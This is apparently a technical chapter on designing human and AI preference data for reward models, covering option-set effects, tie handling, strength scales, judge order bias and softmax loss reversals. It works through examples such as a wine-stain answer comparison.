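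When labels are few, a near-copy of an answer can add information because raters make new judgments about it. If ten raters compare Full with Short and ten others compare Reworded with Short, the developer has twenty opinions on almost the same question and shouldn't discard half of them. For this reason, the definition used by Procaccia and colleagues requires stable scores only when the observed win rates equal the true ones. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas a typical dataset uses each answer in one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as a single alternative. They don't claim to know how common near-copies are, and they doubt that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would divide so neatly by topic.

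The weighted loss also doesn't solve the problem in the wine stain example. If A keeps half the weight and B and C get a quarter each, A's weighted average win rate is 0.525 and B's is 0.600, so B still wins. The method can discount copies that raters consider equally good, but Full and its hot-water version differ by a few words that matter to everyone. An embedding may place them very close together, so a developer who relies on distance alone would treat the mistake as a rewording.

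### The quality gap and the source of each answer

Developers also have to decide how good the answers should be and which models should write them. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied these choices one at a time. For each prompt, the researchers took four answers from the model they were about to train, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and four from other models. An AI judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scores to build pairs. Each experiment used 30,000 pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The table shows differences in the average score across a range of benchmarks, on a 100-point scale.

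| Pairs that did better | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2 or 3 points between the answers | Gap of 1 point | +1.3 |
| Gap of 2 or 3 points | Gap of 4 points or more | +5.4 |
| Preferred answer scored at least 8 | Preferred answer scored at most 6, with similar gaps | +9.4 |
| One answer from the trained model, one from another | Both from other models | +1.4 |
| One answer from the trained model, one from another | Both from the trained model | +2.6 |

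The quality of the preferred answer has the largest effect. The model learned more from comparing an answer scored 9 with one scored 7 than from comparing a 3 with a 1. Pairs with very wide gaps in score worked badly, perhaps because the model can judge them correctly just by detecting obvious faults.

These differences are measured against some poor alternatives. He and colleagues added the three improvements in turn to a pipeline that already used the same scoring method, with 14,000 pairs. The gains were 0.5 points for the gap, 1.4 for quality and 0.7 for mixing sources.

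Mixing sources is harmful if the source predicts which answer wins. In an experiment by He and colleagues, half the answers still came from the model being trained, but the pairs were arranged so that its answers always won or always lost. The model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks after training on the ordinary mixture, 23.4 when its own answers always won, and 15.9 when they always lost, slightly below its score of 16.9 before any of this training. The researchers think the model learned to recognize superficial marks of the source. They attribute the drop to 15.9 to DPO, which keeps making the model's own outputs less likely when its answers always lose.

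A reward model could take the same shortcut. If a stronger model writes most of the winning answers, its habits of layout and phrasing predict the label as well as its accuracy does. But this experiment did not involve training a reward model or using human raters. The advice to compare only good answers may be particularly unsuitable for reward models, which also have to recognize bad answers. The policy will produce some bad answers during training, and a reward model trained only on answers that score 7 or 9 has no examples of answers that score 3.

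### Asking for answers that differ

A set of good answers from several models can still leave out what some raters want. Zhang and colleagues found for Community Alignment that four samples from one model often express the same values. They therefore had one model write the four answers together, so that after writing one answer it would be less likely to write a similar one. Their central instruction was "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", and they did not specify which values.

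Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models with a method they call negatively correlated sampling, in which a model writes the four answers in a set together. With independent sampling, an average of 15% of sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. With negatively correlated sampling, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. Making independent samples more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

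They then tested whether a model could learn from such sets, using the opening prompts of PRISM. An AI judge with one fixed preference, such as for traditional values, labelled three versions of the dataset:

- answers sampled independently from one Llama model
- PRISM's original answers, sampled independently from 21 models
- answers that one Llama model wrote together

The researchers trained two Llama models on each version, and the same judge compared the fine-tuned models with the originals. The fine-tuned models won little more than half the time when trained on either kind of independently sampled answers, and about 70 to 90% of the time when trained on answers written together. The improvement extended to secular and self-expression values, which ordinary answers already favour. A rater who prefers secular answers can't express that preference when every answer in the set is secular.

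The same judge labelled the data and scored the final models, and it assessed only the chosen value. The experiment therefore shows that independent samples can keep a preference from showing up in the training data, but not how much the change would improve a reward model trained on ordinary human choices.

Deliberately varying the answers can also create a compromise set. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each set contained two answers from opposite ends of a scale of values, a balanced answer, and a default answer from Llama. When the researchers averaged each person's choices, leaving out the default, the results clustered around the balanced position. Many people may want balance, but averaging also places anyone who alternates between the two ends in the middle. A compromise effect could also have increased the balanced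 answer's share, since it was the middle option by design. The survey data can't be used to check this because every set included both extremes.

In the dataset, the default answer in each first-turn set is a familiar point of comparison, but it comes from a different source than the other three answers. A developer who copies this design should check whether the default wins or loses unusually often.

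Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide some evidence on how the resulting labels differ from others. They used an AI judge to grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims, then measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the pair.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
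|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Part of the difference comes from the high share of equally agreeable answers in Community Alignment. But even among pairs that differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable answer only 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets. On moral and interpersonal claims that the judge considered wrong, the gap was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more varied answers and more representative raters may help. The datasets differ in raters, prompts, instructions and sampling, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the option sets.

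### Letting an algorithm choose

A developer can also generate many answers and have an algorithm pick the ones whose comparison should improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues did this with pairs of video clips in 2017. They trained several reward models and showed raters the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

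Statisticians have a more exact approach, optimal design, which chooses questions by how much Fisher information the answers should provide. Suppose the reward depends on two features, length and the number of useful points, and the rater picks the best of three answers. Under the softmax formula, the D-optimal criterion (the determinant of the information matrix) works out as

```
information = p1 × p2 × p3 × (2 × area)²
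```

Here p1, p2 and p3 are the predicted chances that the rater will pick each answer. The area is that of the triangle the three answers form on a graph of length against useful points. The algorithm therefore looks for answers that are far apart on the graph and about equally likely to be picked.

In the wine stain example, the set already contains Short and Full, and the algorithm has to choose a third answer. The next table gives length in hundreds of words. The middle column assumes the model has learned nothing yet and gives every answer an equal chance. The last column uses the invented choice shares from the earlier example.

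| Third answer | Information with equal chances | Information with the earlier shares |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| Reworded | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The algorithm would almost never choose Reworded, since it is a near-copy of Full and adds nothing. Padded, the decoy, has some value at first, when the model can't yet predict whether raters like length for its own sake. That value falls by almost 90% once the model predicts that hardly anyone will choose Padded. Exhaustive, the answer that makes Full the compromise, is the best choice in both columns.

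By this calculation, active selection lowers the risk from near-copies and, after the first rounds, from obvious decoys, but it raises the risk from compromise sets. The algorithm tends to choose answers at the edges of the pool because answers that are further apart give more information. Any answer that lies between two of these becomes the middle option. If raters favour the middle, the reward model will learn from their choices that Full is better. A real reward model uses far more than two features, so the algorithm might choose an answer for its extreme tone or layout and accidentally create a decoy on length.

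Selecting answers by predicted uncertainty can also lead to poor choices. For pairs, Fisher information is highest when each answer has an even chance of winning. In the experiments by He and colleagues, however, pairs with a one-point gap did slightly worse than pairs with a gap of two or three. The formula is correct if the labels are as noisy as the model assumes. But a judge that scores two answers 7 and 8 may have made an error, and an algorithm that selects closely scored pairs will collect many such errors.

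Choosing pairs actively avoids compromise and decoy sets, but it changes how often each answer is compared with each of the others. In the A, B, C example, an algorithm would soon stop asking raters to compare B with C, because it could predict that they would prefer B. If comparisons of B with C become less than an eighth as common as each of the other two kinds, the fitted scores rank A first instead of B, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

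### A procedure for building sets

The following procedure is for sets of three and extends easily to four. Steps 1 to 3 also apply to pairs. The procedure combines the results above with the calculations for the wine stain example, but no experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. Generate more answers than the set needs, perhaps eight for a set of three. Take some from the current policy, some from other models, and some from a single request for answers that differ from one another. The independent samples show what the policy normally writes, and the joint request supplies answers that it rarely writes.

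2. Remove or group near-copies. Compare both wording and meaning, since similar wording was sometimes the better predictor of lopsided votes in Chatbot Arena. If two answers differ only in style, keep one of them at random, or give them the same group label so that the training loss can discount them. This matters most for top-choice labels, where two near-copies divide the votes. If they differ in a fact, such as the temperature of the water, show them to raters as a separate pair. Raters will judge the mistake directly, and the developer can limit how much that easy win adds to the better answer's score.

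3. Keep the source from predicting the winner. Count how often each model's answers win, and try to predict the labels from the source alone. Some difference is natural, because some models are better. If one source wins nearly every time, add stronger answers from the others or weaker ones from the winner. Moderate gaps in quality are a reasonable default, but include some poor answers so that the reward model learns to recognize them.

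4. Choose two answers to compare, and draw the third at random from the rest of the pool. An active algorithm can choose the first two. Over many sets, Short and Full will then meet beside long answers, short answers and faulty ones, so no single third answer can bias all their comparisons in the same direction. The developer can also use these sets to measure whether the odds between Short and Full depend on the third answer. Leave a random tenth of the pairs without a third answer as a baseline.

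5. Avoid fixed extremes. If a 700-word answer appears in every set, Full will be the middle option every time it meets Short. Random drawing reduces this problem but can't remove it, because an answer of middling length will still fall in the middle more often than a very short one. For an important pair, use a 700-word third answer in half the sets and a 20-word one in the other half. Full is the middle option in the first half and Short in the second, and the difference between the halves is an estimate of the compromise effect.

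6. Log the whole set. Record every answer shown, its position on the screen, the model and instructions that produced it, and an anonymous code for the rater. Also record the answers that were in the pool but not in the set, and the probability with which the algorithm chose the set. If every pair had some chance of selection, the developer can later weight each comparison by one over its probability, which approximates the scores that uniform sampling would have given. A dataset that keeps only "preferred" and "rejected" makes this correction impossible, and nobody can then check whether Full won on its merits or because of the answers beside it.

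## Designing the response form: ties, strength scales and separate ratings

Once the set is ready, the designer has to decide how raters can record their judgments. Suppose a rater reads Short and Full, the two answers about the wine stain, and finds them equally useful. One form lets the rater click "about the same". Another requires the rater to pick a winner, and a third shows one answer at a time for the rater to score. The reward model learns something different from each form, even though the rater's opinion is the same.

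### Three meanings of "middle option"

The compromise effect favours the middle answer, such as Full between Short and Exhaustive, and a designer can avoid having a middle answer only by changing the set. The middle point is a place on the response scale, such as "about the same" between "A is better" and "B is better", and a designer can delete it from the form. The middle position is a place on the screen, such as the second of three columns, and putting the answers in random order stops it from favouring any one of them.

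Survey researchers have tested the effect of a middle answer by offering it to only a random half of the people asked a question. In experiments on political opinions that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1981, offering a middle answer typically raised the share of people who gave it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The balance between the sides usually changed little among those who still took one. If raters behave the same way, a tie option will reduce the number of decisive labels without much effect on which answer wins. Ties may be more common with chatbot answers, since visitors to Chatbot Arena chose a tie in more than a third of comparisons.

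A rater who clicks the middle point may think the answers are equally good or may have no opinion. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option changes survey results greatly. Rating tasks often ask about qualities that raters have never thought about, so the same problem probably affects preference labels. A form can separate the two meanings by offering both "equally good" and "cannot judge", as Christiano's team did for video clips.

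The middle position matters most when people have no reason to prefer one item to another. Nicholas Christenfeld reported in 1995 that about 60% of the toilet paper used in a public toilet with four cubicles came from the middle two. Raters who have read three different answers have more reason to prefer one, so the effect should be smaller, but it could still decide which of two nearly identical answers wins. Showing each answer equally often in each position removes the middle position's average advantage but not the extra noise in the labels.

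### What each form records

| Form | What it records | What it invites | How to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The winner | Guessing when the answers seem equal | Bradley-Terry |
| Tie option | The winner, or equality | Avoiding hard decisions | A model with ties, or half a win for each answer |
| Strength scale | The winner and the size of the preference | Personal definitions of "much better" | Weights or margins in the loss |
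| Reject-all option | The winner, or that no answer is acceptable | Skipping difficult prompts | An acceptability threshold alongside the scores |
| Separate ratings | A level for each answer | Giving many answers the same score | Regression on the ratings |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) combined these forms in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They gave raters a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a button for "Neither response is valid". They left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for differences.

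Raters had to prefer one response, but ties reappeared when the researchers combined the labels. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. If two raters slightly preferred Response 1 and one slightly preferred Response 2, the average rounded to zero. The researchers excluded the 22% of samples that rounded to zero from training, which discarded many of the close decisions they had forced raters to make. Training on the individual verdicts would have kept the two-to-one split.

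They also excluded the verdicts that both answers were invalid. That is reasonable for a model that learns only which answer is better, but it throws away the information that both were bad. (A reward model can use this information to decide when no answer is good enough, as the section on best-of-n selection explains.)

### Fitting ties

The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a tie. The statistician Roger Davidson added one in 1970. In the notation of *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, each answer has a strength π, which is the exponential of its score, and the formula is

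```
P(i beats j) = π(i) / [ π(i) + π(j) + ν √(π(i)π(j)) ]
P(tie)       = ν √(π(i)π(j)) / [ π(i) + π(j) + ν √(π(i)π(j)) ]
```

The parameter ν measures how readily raters declare ties. If two answers are equally strong, the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), so at ν = 2 half of those verdicts are ties. Ties become rarer as the scores move apart. Among the verdicts that aren't ties, the odds are exactly those of Bradley-Terry. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Turner, 2019) extends the formula to sets of more than two answers.

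Rao and Kupper's 1967 alternative assumes that raters declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, the chance of a win is then the Bradley-Terry chance with the score gap reduced by a constant. The odds of one response winning rather than the other no longer equal the ratio of their strengths, so dropping the ties distorts the estimated score gap even if Rao and Kupper's model is correct.

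Suppose 100 raters compare a detailed answer with a short one for each of two prompts. For the wine stain prompt, 48 prefer the detailed answer, 32 prefer the short one and 20 declare a tie. For the prompt about how long to boil an egg, 24 prefer the detailed answer, 16 prefer the short one and 60 declare a tie. The table shows the detailed answer's estimated score minus the short answer's. Each tie model uses a single tie parameter for both prompts.

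| Treatment of ties | Wine stain | Boiled egg |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Half a win for each answer | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Davidson | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Dropping the ties makes the two prompts look identical, because the detailed answer wins 60% of the remaining verdicts in both. The other three treatments give a smaller gap between the answers for the boiled egg prompt. Davidson's model would also give a gap of 0.41 for both prompts if each had its own ν, because extra ties would then reflect only raters' greater willingness to declare them. With a shared ν, the model can fit more ties only by placing the answers closer together.

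The best estimate depends on why raters declared so many ties on the egg prompt. If the answers were about equally good, the gap should be smaller. If the raters were bored and clicked "about the same" to finish sooner, dropping the ties gives a better estimate. Davidson's model fits the tie rates poorly, since it predicts ties in about 40% of verdicts on each prompt and the actual rates were 20% and 60%. A developer who sees such a mismatch should let ν vary with the rater or the type of prompt.

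In deciding how to count ties, the developer also assumes something about how those raters would have chosen without a tie option. If the 20 people who declared a tie on the wine stain had to choose and flipped coins, the result would be 58 to 42, the same as counting half-wins. If they leaned the same way as everyone else, it would be 60 to 40, the same as dropping the ties. The developer could test which assumption is more accurate by giving some raters a form with a tie option and others a form without one.

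In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), Davidson's model fitted significantly worse than dropping ties, splitting them or counting them as wins for both sides. However, those ties came from a rule about when two algorithms performed almost equally well, not from raters. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties in preference models, but leaves datasets with human-labelled ties to future work. Counting a tie as half a win for each side is therefore a sensible baseline. This can estimate the options' strengths well, although it doesn't give correct probabilities for wins and ties.

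### Strength scales

A strength scale can reveal preferences between answers that nobody has compared. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, and so probably prefers B to C. Forced choices would show only that this person prefers A to both, which isn't enough to infer a preference between B and C.

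The simplest way to use the scale is to count each level as a fraction of a win. *Before the Action* (2026) used an AI judge to compare sets of hypotheses on a five-level scale and counted the levels as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 wins. These values are a convention, since nothing in the verdicts shows that "significantly better" is twice as far from a tie as "better".

Wang and colleagues tried two other methods on their six-step scale. In the formulas, m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

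```
margin loss = − log σ( s(preferred) − s(rejected) − m )
scaled loss = − m × log σ( s(preferred) − s(rejected) )
```

The margin loss pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating the stronger preferences in the dataset. On RewardBench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two answers, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both reached 91.5%, while the scaled loss reached 92.7%. The strength scale helped with only one of the two methods, and the gain came from training on a single dataset of 6,766 pairs.

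Asking raters how strong their preferences are takes more effort, and they may not know. Kaufmann and colleagues propose inferring strength from response time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. They compare times only within groups, such as one rater's verdicts, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, their method needed 61 to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The response times were simulated too, and for chatbot answers they would also depend on length, so a rater may need three minutes to choose between Exhaustive and Full just because there is so much to read.

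On an explicit strength scale, one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so a developer should check how each rater uses the scale before giving the stronger labels more weight.

### Order on the screen and ties made by corrections

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This could be an effect of order, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The same raters also gave the second response the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% against 33.9%), which fits either explanation. Randomizing the order would have distinguished between them.

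AI judges can be much more sensitive to the order of the answers. More than half the verdicts reversed with the order in the panel that Awuni and colleagues tested, and the rate ranged from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses in q² + (1 − q)² of cases, so Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88. But in *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of how well AI judges recognize appropriate use of a user's history, five judges chose the same response in both orders 90.5% of the time.

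A common remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This cancels a pure order effect, but as Awuni and colleagues point out, it also discards any real preference in pairs where the verdict reverses. Suppose a judge favours Full over Short by 0.5 in log-odds and also favours whichever answer comes first by 2. It picks Full 92% of the time when Full comes first and 18% when Full comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, they conflict 77% of the time and are recorded as a tie.

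| Treatment of conflicting verdicts | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.00 |
| Half a win for each answer | 0.21 |
| Kept, with an order term in the model | 0.50 |

Only the order term recovers the true gap. Dropping the conflicts doubles it, because an answer now has to win twice to count. The model with an order term is

```
log-odds that the first answer shown wins = s(first) − s(second) + b
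```

where b is the advantage of coming first. The developer can estimate b from the same verdicts, provided each pair appears in both orders. Davidson and Beaver showed in 1977 how to include ties in such a model as well.

Instructions can also create false ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied what happens when a developer tells an AI judge to ignore source labels and citations. Citations did bias the judges. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the cited one 85.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time.

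The researchers then wrote pairs in which both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the reasoning. Two annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of 100 pairs. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude picked the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and nearly all their other verdicts were ties. With the strictest prompt, these rates fell to between 11 and 15%, and GPT-5.5's rate was 2%. The judges still recognized plainly wrong answers with at least 93% accuracy, so a check on obvious errors would have missed the problem.

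Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step method, and with it the judges picked the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time. One model call removes the citations and records the reasoning in each answer, including any gaps, and a second call compares the records. This uses about four times as many tokens, and writing the record may already involve some of the judging. A tie rate is hard to interpret unless the developer knows whether the answers differ, so a test set should include pairs that people consider equal, pairs with a moderate difference and pairs with an obvious one.

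### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

Separate ratings avoid option-set effects in principle, because the rater sees only one answer. The main experiment by Tripathi and colleagues shows another advantage. They took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and recorded which answer each of four open-weight judges preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing the facts. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

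On average about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% for separate scores from 1 to 7. The pattern was the same for all three style changes and for small and large judges. In the wine stain example, if Short opened with "Any professional cleaner will tell you", it might beat Full in a comparison but get the same score as before.

Part of this difference may come from how coarse the scores are. A judge that gives both answers a 6 before and after the rewriting counts as not flipping, even if it gives every answer a 6. To address this, Tripathi and colleagues used questions with checkable formatting rules. When one answer broke a rule but sounded assertive, judges giving scores still identified the better answer about as often as before, but the accuracy of judges making comparisons fell sharply. When both answers followed all the rules, the judges gave them equal scores in 84.6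 to 93.2% of cases but declared a tie in only 2.4 to 7.3% of comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes similar behaviour in two small OpenAI models. The scores they gave the two answers differed by an average of 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other on a 10-point scale, with no significant difference overall. When comparing the answers directly, the models still picked winners, and on many questions with almost equal scores the winner changed when the researchers asked again.

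Other studies strongly support comparison. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of pairs had equal scores. When comparing, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. With unresolved ties counted as coin flips, its accuracy against the reference scores was 60.5% for separate scoring and 80.6% for comparison. Comparison was also correct for 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs with equal scores but different reference values, so most of those ties hid a difference that the judge could detect.

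The pairs in *PersEvalBench* show the trade-off most clearly, since one answer in each was right and the other contained a planted error. Separate scores ranked the right answer higher in 63.0% of 403 pairs, tied in 35.9% and ranked the wrong answer higher in 1.1%. Comparisons were right in 89.0% of pairs and wrong in most of the rest. If coin flips settled the tied scores, separate scoring would be right about 81% of the time. Comparison is better for a developer who needs a verdict on every pair, but separate scoring is better if a wrong label does more harm than a missing one.

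Scores also vary more between judges than comparisons do. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline and barely disagreed about which systems were better. When they scored the systems on a generic scale from 0 to 5, their disagreements about particular systems were about as large as the differences between the systems. A more specific scoring template reduced these disagreements but didn't eliminate them. Human scores drift too. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at people in PRISM who had rated answers to two similar prompts, and found that the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. Not all of this is error, because similar prompts can get answers of different quality.

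These results conflict less than they seem to, because comparison makes judges more sensitive both to differences that shouldn't matter, as in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, and to differences that should, as in Landesberg's.

### When ratings and choices disagree

The answer with the higher rating often doesn't win a direct comparison, which suggests that the two formats differ in more than precision. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, independently, comparisons of the same answers that allowed a verdict of "equal". The ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and 59.4% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5.

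These figures overstate the conflict between ratings and comparisons. A pair counts as a disagreement even if the rater gives both answers a 5 and only slightly prefers one. Two sets of random verdicts with three equally likely outcomes would disagree 67% of the time. People also disagreed with one another on comparisons alone. Agreement between a fourth annotator and the other three was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". Some differences between ratings and comparisons were systematic, though. People tended to give higher ratings to denser answers but to choose the more accurate answer in comparisons.

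The format also affected the final evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on AI ratings and another on AI comparisons, and used each to select answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the model trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who tests a reward model with the same form used to collect its labels may therefore overestimate the advantage of that form.

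In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by contrast, ratings and preferences had a correlation of 0.90. They disagreed mainly when two responses had the same helpfulness score, where raters still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The match is probably closer because these raters saw both responses while scoring them, which made each score partly a comparison.

In a 1996 paper that explains why this should matter, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary ($27 against $19), but those who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary ($24 against $20). Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so when they see one alone they judge it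 by its condition. When they see both, they can tell that one has twice as many entries.

Hsee called the two situations joint and separate evaluation. In separate evaluation, people rely on qualities they can judge without a comparison. A rater who sees only Short may not realize that it leaves out five useful points, but can tell whether it is friendly and well laid out. The missing points become obvious when the rater also sees Full. On this account, comparison should favour accuracy and completeness, which fits what Bansal and colleagues found about accuracy.

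It can be reconciled with the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, in which comparison gave style more influence, because a slightly more assertive tone is also hard to notice without the plainer version beside it. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later found that people who see options side by side overestimate how much the difference will matter when they experience only one. Chatbot users normally read a single answer, so some differences that decide a comparison may not matter to them. Others, such as a missing warning about hot water, matter a great deal even though the user would never notice them.

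### Which form to use

| Purpose | Form | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model to rank answers to the same prompt | Comparison with "equally good" and "cannot judge" | Keep the ties, and compare the half-win fit with Davidson's |
| Get as many decisions as possible on answers known to differ | Forced choice | Balance the order and keep each rater's verdict |
| Learn how much better one answer is | Strength scale with four to six steps | Check how each rater uses the steps |
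| Filter training data by a minimum standard | Separate ratings with a description of each level | Include reference answers to detect drift |
| Check formatting or other explicit rules | Separate ratings, one rule at a time | Expect ties, and don't break them with a comparison of style |
| Have an AI judge choose between close answers | Comparison in both orders | Fit an order term instead of turning conflicts into ties |
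| Find out when every answer is bad | Comparison with a reject-all option | Check whether some raters use it to skip work |
| Predict how satisfied users will be with one answer | Separate ratings by people who haven't seen the alternatives | Check accuracy separately |

Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons performed about equally well if the loss used all the information in the labels. On RewardBench, their best model trained on ratings scored 93.0%, their best trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7%, and a model trained on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7%. Only the ratings model's scores have a fixed meaning, from 0 for unhelpful to 4 for perfectly helpful, so only those scores can be used with a rule such as "discard everything below 3".

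A developer with the budget for one extra check can collect separate ratings and direct comparisons on a few hundred pairs, using different people for each, and then read the pairs where the higher-rated answer loses the comparison. If most of these reversals come from tone or layout, the comparison guidelines need to specify how much those count. If most come from errors that raters noticed only when they saw both answers, the people giving separate ratings need a reference answer to check against.

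## Turning multi-option labels into a training loss

After collecting choices from sets of three or more answers, a developer needs a formula to turn them into scores. With larger sets, two developers can use the same labels and get reward models that rank the answers in opposite orders, because their formulas assume different reasons for a rater's choice.

### When the more popular kind of answer gets the lower score

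*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) proves that a standard softmax can favour answers that most raters don't want. The proof uses two types of rater and two kinds of answer. Each rater wants one kind and picks at random among answers of that kind. The answers in a set are independent samples from one policy, and the reward model gives each kind a single score.

Suppose 60% of raters want a detailed answer about the wine stain and 40% want a short one. If the set contains two detailed answers and one short one, the detailed answers each get 30% of choices and the short one gets 40%. A softmax can match these shares only by scoring the short answer log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 higher than each detailed one. If raters had seen one answer of each kind, the detailed one would have won 60% of the time and scored higher.

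The popular kind gets the lower score whenever its share of the choices is smaller than its share of the answers shown. With equal scores, the softmax would predict that two detailed answers out of three win two thirds of the time. They win only 60%, so training lowers their score. Let z be the probability that the policy writes the popular kind. Among sets of K answers that contain both kinds, the average share of the popular kind is

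```
F = (z − z^K) / (1 − z^K − (1 − z)^K)
```

The order reverses if the share of raters who want the popular kind is below F.

| Answers per set | Policy writes the popular kind 60% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Pairs never cause a reversal in this model. If the policy writes the popular kind 80% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it, the two kinds tie with sets of three, and the popular kind scores lower with sets of four. F is always below z when z is above one half, so a reversal requires the policy to write the popular kind more often than raters want it. Training on earlier labels can make the policy do this, which would make later rounds of labelling riskier.

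Even a small error in the scores can greatly change the policy. Under the penalized objective described earlier, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two kinds of answer by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. With a gap of 0.29 in favour of short answers and a β of 0.1, a policy that began with 80% detailed answers would end with 18%. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, policies trained on enough pairs consistently produced the popular kind, while those trained on larger sets consistently produced the other. They proved the same result for DPO with a softmax over the set.

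Some methods have a related problem even when raters compare only two answers. Inclusive learning uses the policy's log-probability for an answer as its score, and aims to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, 60% of raters prefer the first, and there are 10 equally likely ways to phrase it. The loss makes each phrasing of the first kind 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second. If the second kind also has 10 phrasings, the policy produces the first kind 60% of the time, as intended. If the second has 100, the first kind's share falls to 15/115, or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to phrase them.

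### The experiment with four answers

Xu and colleagues then tested the reversal on a real reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a concise answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. The two training datasets each had 800 sets of answers. Each set in the first dataset had one answer from each model, while each set in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the rater, with a prompt that asked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%.

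The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on each dataset with the softmax loss and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs chose the preferred answer about 70% of the time, roughly what it would get by always choosing GPT-4's answer. The model trained on sets of four did so less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The simulated raters picked an answer by GPT-4 about 70% of the time with both set sizes. In the sets of four, GPT-4 had written 75% of the answers, so it was picked slightly less often than random choice would predict. A softmax fitted to these figures therefore predicts that GPT-4 would win only 44% of pairs. If GPT-4 had written two of three answers (67%) and still been picked 70% of the time, the fitted scores would have kept the right order.

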